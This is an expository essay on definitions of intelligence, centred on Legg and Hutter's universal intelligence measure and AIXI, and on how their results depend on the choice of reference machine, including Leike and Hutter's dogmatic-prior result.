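# Definitions and Measures of Intelligence: Universal, Embodied and Survival-Based Accounts

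## What a definition of intelligence has to do

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to other animals and, more recently, to machines. Psychologists have tested for it since 1905, when Alfred Binet in France devised thirty short tasks for children with learning problems, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s. Neither field has agreed on a definition. Some writers define intelligence as success at goals across many kinds of situations, some tie it to having a body, and others tie it to staying alive.

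Definitions of intelligence differ widely. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy, of which eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford-Binet test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and Anne Anastasi as the combination of abilities that a person needs to survive and get on in a particular culture. The same animal or person can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A cat that has learnt to hide when it hears the word "vet" meets Dearborn's definition but probably not Terman's. A brilliant logician who cannot hold down a job or cook a meal meets Terman's but does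 badly on Anastasi's.

Legg and Hutter, both AI theorists, do not think the disagreement is fundamental. They read many of the definitions as agreeing that intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment, that it has to do with success at some goal, and that it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They condensed this into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But their longer paper of the same year, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), drew these shared features from ten definitions picked because they seemed to them to take a similar perspective, so part of the agreement comes from the selection. They also counted Anastasi's definition as a success-based one like their own, but the two differ in substance because Anastasi named the goals, survival and advancement, whereas Legg and Hutter allow any goal.

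In late September 2026, the magazine *Undark* published Sara Talpos's interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, reports in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (2026) that most of them considered human and machine intelligence fundamentally different, and that the linguist Emily Bender pointed to the way people attach meaning to words. Downes complained that the interviews never explain what makes the two different, and he suspected that the experts do not know. He thinks, though he gave no argument for it, that they are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what each is physically made of. Two people who agree about everything a machine does could still disagree about this if they mean different things by "intelligence".

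### Definition, measure and test

Some of the confusion comes from not distinguishing between definitions, measures and tests. A definition states what intelligence is, a measure is a rule that assigns it a quantity, and a test is a procedure for estimating that quantity. For example, Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn. The intelligence quotient (IQ) is a measure, and Raven's progressive matrices, in which a person picks the shape that best continues a pattern, are a test.

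One can accept any of these and reject the others. Most standard tests, including Raven's, consist of one-off problems. Legg and Hutter point out that someone with a great capacity to learn but very little schooling may do poorly on these. Anyone who shares Dearborn's definition will then blame the test. A better test of the capacity to learn would give feedback after each attempt and record how fast the person improves.

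Measures of intelligence also depend on assumptions. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists now fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Both methods score a person relative to a human group. Legg and Hutter consider a relative score unsuitable for machines and want an absolute measure, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances.

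The behaviour that an observer sees is also different from the inner capacity that supposedly causes it. In one entry of the collection, the psychologist Hans Eysenck used "intelligence" in three senses, each with its own letter: the brain's anatomy and physiology, their expression in everyday behaviour, and performance on tests. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and he named the common element *g*, for general intelligence. He observed the correlation, but the claim that a single ability lies behind it is a hypothesis. Legg and Hutter favour a behavioural definition. They treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and accept that quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. Someone who locates intelligence in the cause can grant that a machine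 performs exactly as a person does and still deny that it is intelligent.

In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring set all these distinctions aside and defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that Boring thought every test result mixes a common factor with an ability specific to that task, so no test can measure pure intelligence. Adding up scores from many different tasks should roughly cancel out the specific abilities and leave the common factor. Boring offered his definition as a starting point, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

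Boring's remark makes the definition, measure and test of intelligence one thing, so nobody can object that a test has got intelligence wrong. Taken literally, it implies that each generation is more intelligent than the last by the amount of the Flynn effect, the steady rise in average IQ scores, which Chen puts at 5 to 25 points per generation. Many scholars reject that conclusion, but to do so they need an idea of intelligence that is separate from the score. The definition also excludes infants, dogs and people who cannot read, since they cannot take the test. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and a high score from one of these is poor evidence of anything else it can do. A person's score is informative because human mental abilities are correlated, but a machine's abilities need not be.

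### Carnap's four criteria

If the tests cannot supply the definition, we need another way to choose among the candidates. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed one in a 1950 book on the foundations of probability, where he wanted to replace the loose everyday concept of probability with an exact one, a process he called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, no explication is the only correct one, but some serve a given purpose better than others. Carnap listed four criteria for judging them. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied these criteria to intelligence, and Chen adopted them from Wang.

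**Similarity to ordinary use.** The new concept should fit most, but not necessarily all, of the cases in which people used the old word. Biologists departed from common usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, and this improved biology. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is simple and exact but departs too far because it has nothing to do with intelligence. According to Wang, a definition that does not apply to an average human being describes a different subject, while one that depends on human biology or history rules out animal and machine intelligence from the outset. He also holds that a definition that counts every list-sorting program as intelligent is too broad to be useful.

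**Exactness.** The definition should specify, as far as possible, when the word "intelligence" applies and to what degree. Wang therefore excludes definitions that rely on words such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining them first. Terman's definition of intelligence as abstract thinking fails this requirement. Chen adds that the terms must mean the same for people as for machines, and "memory" does not, since one can buy more of it for a computer. Mathematics helps only partly. Wang observes that people still dispute how to apply the axioms of probability, even though the axioms are exact.

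Carnap wanted a concept to be **fruitful**, meaning that it figures in many general laws. His model was temperature. Science went from "warm" to "warmer than" to a number of degrees, and the number turned out to be connected to much of physics. Having a number is not enough, though. Carnap also mentioned psychological quantities that researchers had defined exactly, by describing a test, and later dropped because no laws linked them to anything else.

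Wang and Chen want different things from this criterion, so a definition could do well by one's standard and badly by the other's. Wang wants a definition to guide people who build AI systems, above all by showing which features of human intelligence they must reproduce and which they can leave out. Chen wants to compare people with machines fairly, and so asks whether researchers can run the test at a reasonable cost and whether its results match performance outside the test.

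**Simplicity.** This comes last, and for Carnap it mainly decides between concepts that are about equally good in other respects.

The criteria can conflict with one another. Wang treats the final choice as a compromise, a kind of weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights, so a great strength can make up for a weakness. Chen instead rejects any definition that is seriously deficient on even one criterion. Boring's definition fails this test, although Chen credits it with clear wording and a long record of usefulness in psychology, education and law. It does badly on similarity because it excludes so many creatures, and on fruitfulness once machines take the tests, because their training data may have contained the questions. Separate IQ tests for machines would not solve the problem, since a score of 130 would then mean different things for humans and machines. The definition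 is also less simple than it looks, because the single score depends on several subtests, a scheme for weighting them, and the assumption that the special abilities cancel out.

The criteria do not settle which definition is best. Wang arrives at adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while Chen uses the same four criteria and arrives at the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Peter Strawson objected to the method itself in 1963, saying that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is ambiguous. His work on probability gives this answer some support. He found that people used the word both for the degree to which evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered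 both. "Intelligence" may be ambiguous in the same way, in which case some of the rival definitions define different concepts.

### Agent, environment, policy and reward

Much of the later argument uses terms that Legg and Hutter took from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An *agent* is the system that chooses actions. The *environment* is everything that receives those actions and sends back observations and rewards. A *reward* is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on the history so far.

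Legg and Hutter illustrate this with their Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment consists of the coins and whoever tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 or $0.

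Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head. The table gives the average winnings per round for these coins and, for comparison, for two coins that each land heads 80 per cent of the time.

| Guess | Winning tosses | Chance of winning, fair coins | Average reward, fair coins | Average reward, biased coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | tails–tails | 1/4 | $0.25 | $0.04 |
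| 1 head | heads–tails, tails–heads | 1/2 | $0.50 | $0.32 |
| 2 heads | heads–heads | 1/4 | $0.25 | $0.64 |

With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which earns about $50 over a hundred rounds. With the biased coins, the same policy earns about $32, while always guessing two would earn $64. Guessing two earns more than guessing one whenever each coin lands heads more than two times in three. A more capable agent follows a policy of guessing one head at first, keeping count of the results and changing its guess if the coins look biased. Legg and Hutter write a policy as a function π that gives the probability of each possible action for any history of observations, rewards and actions. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at those probabilities, so the agent may be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

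Legg and Hutter chose reward as the way to convey a goal because the alternatives were too narrow. An agent with a built-in goal can pursue only that goal, and many agents can't be told a goal in words. A dog can't, for example, but a trainer can teach it by giving it food when it does the right thing. An agent guided by reward always tries to collect as much of it as it can, so its goal can be almost anything, depending on what the environment rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that an agent that fails may have been unable to solve the problem, or may never have worked out what the problem was.

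Accounts of intelligence differ on three questions, which the game illustrates. The first is where goals come from. Whoever sets up the game decides that a correct guess is worth a dollar, and some hold that goals assigned this way are no substitute for those that arise from an organism's own need to stay alive. The second is whether intelligence needs a body, since the player of this game needs only a way to receive and send symbols. The third is whether there is one scale. Always guessing one head is the best policy with fair coins, but with the biased ones it earns half of what the best policy would. Anyone who wants to give an agent a single score must therefore decide how much each environment counts, and it is not obvious that one such decision could be right for people, animals and machines alike.

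## The universal intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter built their measure from one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To turn it into a formula, they had to decide what counts as success in a single environment, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each one.

### Success in one environment

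An agent succeeds by collecting reward, but which of two agents is more successful can depend on the period measured. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends its first 80 rounds trying things out, earning an average of 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and the second agent is ahead after that. Which agent did better depends on how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later.

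Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a discount rate, which shrinks each reward by a fixed proportion for every round of delay. At a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with this rate plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter found such a fixed horizon unacceptable in a universal measure, because for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single measure, and each discount rate would produce a different one.

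Legg and Hutter considered a discount that falls with the square of the delay, which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They chose a simpler approach, allowing only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. This keeps the sum finite without requiring a choice of discount rate. An agent's success in an environment is the expected value of this sum, written V, which lies between 0 and 1. Some such condition is necessary. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, a 2023 paper that follows Legg and Hutter here, gives the example of an environment that gives rewards of −1 and +1 in turn, whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, so V is undefined.

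The Two Coins Game doesn't qualify as it stands, since a player who never stops can collect unlimited reward. We could fix this by giving a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which adds up to 1. Always guessing one head with fair coins then gives V = 0.5. Rewards of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, with 1/(k(k + 1)) in round k, also add up to 1 and give the same V. But the choice affects how much a slow learner can collect. If an agent takes ten rounds to notice that the coins are biased, about a thousandth of the total reward is left in the first version, and an eleventh in the second.

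So the trade-off between early and late rewards remains, but it is now part of each environment, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. Both also co-wrote a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). *From AGI to ASI* states that tasks of unlimited length have no uniquely best trade-off between near and distant rewards, and that someone has to choose a discounting scheme.

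Another complaint is that rewards in the real world need not stay below 1. Legg and Hutter reply that, strictly speaking, the universe gives no rewards. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and in people this happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They couldn't let the agent set its own rewards, because a perfect agent would always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the environment. For simplicity, they included the goal system in the environment.

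### Which environments count

Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Legg and Hutter want a measure that reflects this difference, so they make the range of environments as wide as they can. Formally, an environment μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The set of all such environments is too large, because most have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

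Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can work out. Random environments can qualify. No program can predict a series of coin tosses, but a very short one can assign equal probability to heads and tails, which is all the definition requires. Critics objected that the physical universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that all known laws of physics are computable in this sense, including those of quantum theory and chaotic systems. Even if someone discovered an incomputable law, computable environments would still approximate the world very closely in a huge range of situations.

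### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Any equal weight above zero would make the weights add up to infinity, and a weight of zero would make every agent's score zero. Legg and Hutter decide which environments count for more by using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

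Legg and Hutter argue that we already treat Occam's razor as part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because it comes from the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter want agents to do better on average if they use the razor, even if it sometimes leads them to disaster, as in the ten-dollar-note game discussed later.

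To apply the razor, they need a number for how simple an environment is. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. In symbols:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, p is a program, and U(p) is what the machine outputs when it runs p. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Legg and Hutter extend the idea to environments by numbering all the computable ones and defining an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. The next section discusses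 how much the results depend on the choice of reference machine.

Each environment then gets a weight of 2^(−K), so every additional bit of complexity halves the weight. This is the probability of producing a particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

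In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. Machine learning researchers also favour simplicity, but Dominitz and Manski say this is because simple models are easier to compute with and predict better outside the training data.

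I think part of the weighting survives this objection.

If the weights have a finite total, finitely many environments must hold most of it. So whatever the weights, the infinitely many environments above some level of complexity together count for very little. But this doesn't explain why the weight should halve with each additional bit of complexity, or why an environment should outweigh a slightly more complex one. Legg and Hutter need Occam's razor to justify those choices.

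### The formula and an example

The complete measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, and π is the agent's policy. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, and μ is one of them. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Σ means adding up the results for all the environments. Goals have no separate symbol because each environment includes its rule for giving rewards. Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

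Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in C and none in A or B. A generalist does well in A, moderately in B and badly in C.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist: V | Specialist: weight × V | Generalist: V | Generalist: weight × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
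| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.001** | | **0.216** |

The generalist's total is about 220 times the specialist's, and nearly all of the generalist's total comes from A. Even an agent with perfect scores in B and C would total only 0.032 if it scored zero in A.

The full measure is weighted just as heavily towards simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The paper treats this as a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments. Legg and Hutter intend this weighting as an application of Occam's razor, but it means that the "wide range of environments" in their definition is narrower in practice than the infinite sum suggests.

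### Complexity and difficulty

The measure contains no term for difficulty, although people often describe intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter distinguish difficulty from complexity with the example of an environment that has an intricate structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This environment is very complex but also very easy, because doing nothing is as good as anything else. They define a problem as difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex.

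Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to compare hypotheses about it, and by Occam's razor it should prefer the simpler hypothesis. The complexity of a good solution is a separate matter.

This definition of difficulty also leaves out computing time. Chess has short rules, and a short program could play it perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, but the search would take far too long to be useful. Chess is therefore not very difficult by Legg and Hutter's definition, although it is hard for people and computers. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists the lack of an actual measure of difficulty among the recurring problems in turning the formula into a test.

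### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter didn't calculate Υ for any real system. They checked the formula by considering whether it would rank some simple agents sensibly.

Legg and Hutter start with an agent that acts at random, which they rank below every other agent that isn't actively trying to do badly. It gets some reward in environments where any agent would, but its score is low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

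The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some regularity that this agent can use, so it should outscore both the random agent and Deep Blue.

Legg and Hutter describe an environment that separates the simple learner from an agent with a longer memory. It has two actions, up and down. The agent gets a reward of 2^(−k) in round k if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing if it repeats. The best policy is to alternate. The simple learner can't discover this because its table doesn't include its own previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can. It can also learn everything the simple learner can, so Legg and Hutter rank it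 higher.

The simple learner may do worse here than the random agent. If it switches from up to down and gets a reward, its table favours down, so it keeps choosing down and gets no further reward. The random agent switches half the time, so it keeps getting rewards. The ranking concerns the weighted total over all environments, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows that the ranking rests on a plausible argument rather than a proof.

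The last agent can plan, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), and climbing gives none. An agent that climbs slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k), sixteen times the reward for resting. The agents described so far look only at the next reward, so they mostly stay at the bottom. The last agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs. If it alternates between climbing and sliding from the first round onwards, it receives 1/3 in total, compared with 1/16 for always resting.

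For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to tell which scores higher, and they don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that some machine learning algorithms might score higher than people. If nobody would call those algorithms intelligent, the measure would do badly on Carnap's first criterion, similarity to ordinary use.

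### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the best possible agent by this measure in 2000, and called it AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that better predicted what happened gain weight relative to the others.

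Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example were the only hypotheses. At first A is 8 times as likely as B and 256 times as likely as C. If AIXI then observes something that could never happen in A, it discards A, and B is now 32 times as likely as C. If each later observation is twice as likely in C as in B, then B and C are equally likely after five observations, and C is 32 times as likely as B after ten.

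AIXI uses these weights to plan. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the planning rule as a long chain of alternating choices and averages. For each action available now, AIXI considers every observation and reward that might follow, then its best action in each case, and so on to the end of its life. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries unfamiliar actions when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

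*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. A specialist can still beat AIXI in the one environment for which it was built, just as the specialist above beats the generalist in C. AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. Stronger support comes from Hutter's proof that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every environment where a general agent can achieve this.

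Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that produces an object, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Even if we could compute K, planning would take too much computation. In the Two Coins Game, three possible guesses and three possible results make nine branches per round, so looking 20 rounds ahead means considering about 12 billion billion sequences. A comment on the forum post *new intro textbook on aixi* adds that AIXI has to compare the expected values of its options, and if two are exactly equal, better and better approximations may never settle which to choose. According to the comment, a program can still compute a good approximation of AIXI in the limit.

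Much of the work since 2007 concerns such approximations. The standard textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), keeps the theory's foundations and still presents AIXI as the "gold standard" for intelligent behaviour. It also keeps Occam's razor and, in a line that Dominitz and Manski quote, calls it the most important philosophical tool for science. The book is a gentler introduction than Hutter's 2005 book and adds two decades of results, including algorithms that readers can run. One algorithm replaces the set of all programs with context tree weighting, an efficient way of averaging many models that predict from recent history, and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of the possible futures instead of examining them all. The book also has chapters on other universal agents, settings with several agents and safety.

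*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function instead of a sum of rewards. The function assigns a number to the whole history of actions and observations. It must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on that number.

### The case for the measure

The measure's main strength is its generality. It applies to anything that receives and sends information, whatever its senses, materials or inner workings. Legg and Hutter doubt that a broader measure is possible, because it would have to include well-defined problems that no computer could pose. This seems to conflict with the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted view that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure.

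The measure is also exact. It doesn't use terms such as "abstract thinking" or "consciousness", and anyone who disagrees with it can point to the symbol they object to. Finally, it isn't centred on humans. Unlike IQ, Υ is an absolute number. The designers of an IQ test decide which abilities to include, whereas the weights in Υ come from the theory of computation. A particular culture or species can influence them only through the choice of reference machine.

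The measure's obvious weakness is that nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter defend it by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice they run a limited set of tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Boring's definition of intelligence has the same problem, because programs can be written to solve IQ questions. The comparison justifies separating the definition from the test, but the definition is useful only if workable tests can approximate it. A later section covers attempts to build such tests.

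Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now call the measure the Legg-Hutter score. They use it to describe a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, with AIXI at the far end, but say they don't mean it literally. They also mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in ours. One could restrict the measure to tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees proved for AIXI and bring back the human standpoint that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

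### The look-up table and the Chinese room

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation, but would seem to have no intelligence of its own. The same objection applies to Υ, because Υ depends only on what an agent does.

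A large enough finite table could come as close as one likes to any agent's score on the measure, even AIXI's, although nobody would know what to write in it. This is because the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the environments' weights, so events far enough in the future and environments of high enough complexity make almost no difference to the total.

Legg and Hutter accept that a machine could reach a very high Υ with an absurdly large table instead of a clever algorithm, since it could still solve a huge range of problems. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computing resources. Efficiency matters to people who build AI, but if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

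John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar objection. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering written questions in Chinese. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a system can behave as if it understands without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, Υ already measures it in part, since Υ covers all such situations. If it has no such effect, they argue, it has no practical importance, and they aren't sure how one would define it. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will.

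These replies suit Legg and Hutter's stated aim of building powerful and flexible machines, but they may be less satisfying to someone who wants to know what intelligence is. The measure attributes intelligence to the table, while most people would credit the table's answers to whoever worked them out. Searle could also say that understanding is part of what "intelligence" means, whether or not it affects performance.

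Anyone who accepts the replies must hold that two systems with the same policy are equally intelligent, however different they are inside. On this view, a system's construction, its history and whether it is alive affect its intelligence only by affecting what it would do in some environment.

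## How far the universal measure depends on an arbitrary choice

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify the machine, and each choice gives a different set of scores. Legg and Hutter use a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity to argue that the choice matters little.

### A constant in the exponent

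Call two universal machines U and W. Because W is universal, some program makes it behave exactly like U. This program is an interpreter, and anyone with a program for U can run it on W by putting the interpreter in front. The shortest program for an object on W is therefore longer than the shortest on U by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so if c is the length of the longer interpreter:

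|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c, for every object x

Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines, and conclude that K is nearly independent of the machine. The conclusion is fair for large objects. If the shortest program on U has a billion bits and c is 1,000, switching to W changes the length by at most one part in a million.

The intelligence measure, however, weights each environment by 2^(−K), so the constant appears in an exponent. A difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and 100 bits by a factor of more than 10^30. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the same problem for trained predictors. Changing the machine preserves the form of their performance guarantee, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the interpreter.

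In the earlier example, the generalist scored 0.216 and the specialist 0.001. Suppose the complexities in that example were measured on U, and that W reverses their order.

| Environment | Bits on U | Bits on W | Weight on W | Specialist: weight × V | Generalist: weight × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
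| **Total** | | | | **0.25** | **0.041** |

The specialist now scores six times as much as the generalist, although neither behaves any differently. No complexity has changed by more than 8 bits, the size of one typed character. The change has reversed the ranking of the two agents, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

The constant can be far larger than 8. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines tossing a coin a million times and recording the results as a string. On an ordinary machine, a random program prints this string with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a machine that prints the string whenever its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but a random program on it prints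 the string with a probability of more than 1/2. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, applied the same method to the intelligence measure. He proved that for any computable environment μ and any ε above zero, there is a reference machine on which every agent scores at least V/2 and less than V/2 + ε, where V is the agent's value in μ. His machine runs μ when the program is the single bit 1, and it accepts ordinary programs only after a long row of zeros. If μ is chess and the row has eleven zeros, Deep Blue scores about 0.5, which is close to the maximum. An agent that always loses at chess but does well everywhere else scores less than 0.001.

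Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by the number of its states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would then make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but didn't prove it.

### A prior that makes AIXI follow any policy

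Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity. Their setting differs slightly from that of 2007. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, a discount keeps the total finite, and V is rescaled to the same range. There are finitely many actions and observations. The set of environments is a little larger because it includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

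A *universal prior* gives every environment in the set a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. Averaging the environments by these weights produces a *universal mixture*, written ξ. AIXI is the agent that does best in ξ, and a policy's universal intelligence is its value V in ξ. Leike and Hutter's main tool is a lemma showing that a universal mixture remains universal after adding a large share of any one environment and scaling the rest down.

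They use this to build what they call the dogmatic prior. They prove that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the value under ξ of continuing with π is above ε.

To prove it, Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then set ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. If ε is 0.1, ν outweighs ξ by ten to one. An agent that follows π sees the same things in both, so its observations never change these odds. If it departs from π, it faces hell with probability 10/11, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.091. Following π is worth more than 0.1, so AIXI keeps following it.

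In the Two Coins Game, π could be the policy of always guessing one head, which earns half as much as guessing two when the coins are biased. If ε is small enough, AIXI keeps guessing one head. It observes that two heads come up in 64 per cent of tosses, but this is no evidence against the hypothesis that a different guess leads to hell. Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which AIXI follows a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half the bits right.

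It follows that for any computable policy and any ε above zero, some universal mixture produces an AIXI whose V is within ε of that policy's in every environment. Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about universal intelligence:

- For any mixture used to score agents and any ε above zero, there is an AIXI, built with another mixture, that scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI and any ε above zero, there is a mixture on which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
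- For any computable policy and any ε above zero, there is a mixture on which that policy scores within ε of the best possible score.

Doing nothing is a computable policy, so on some version of the universal measure, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. That maximum may itself be low, because any other behavior lowers an agent's score on that version.

The proof treats the mixture ξ as an environment, but Legg and Hutter's original set doesn't contain ξ because no program can compute it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets without the mixture by pairing each environment with a twin and giving most of the weight to the twins. Each twin is identical to its original as long as the agent follows π, and otherwise leads to hell.

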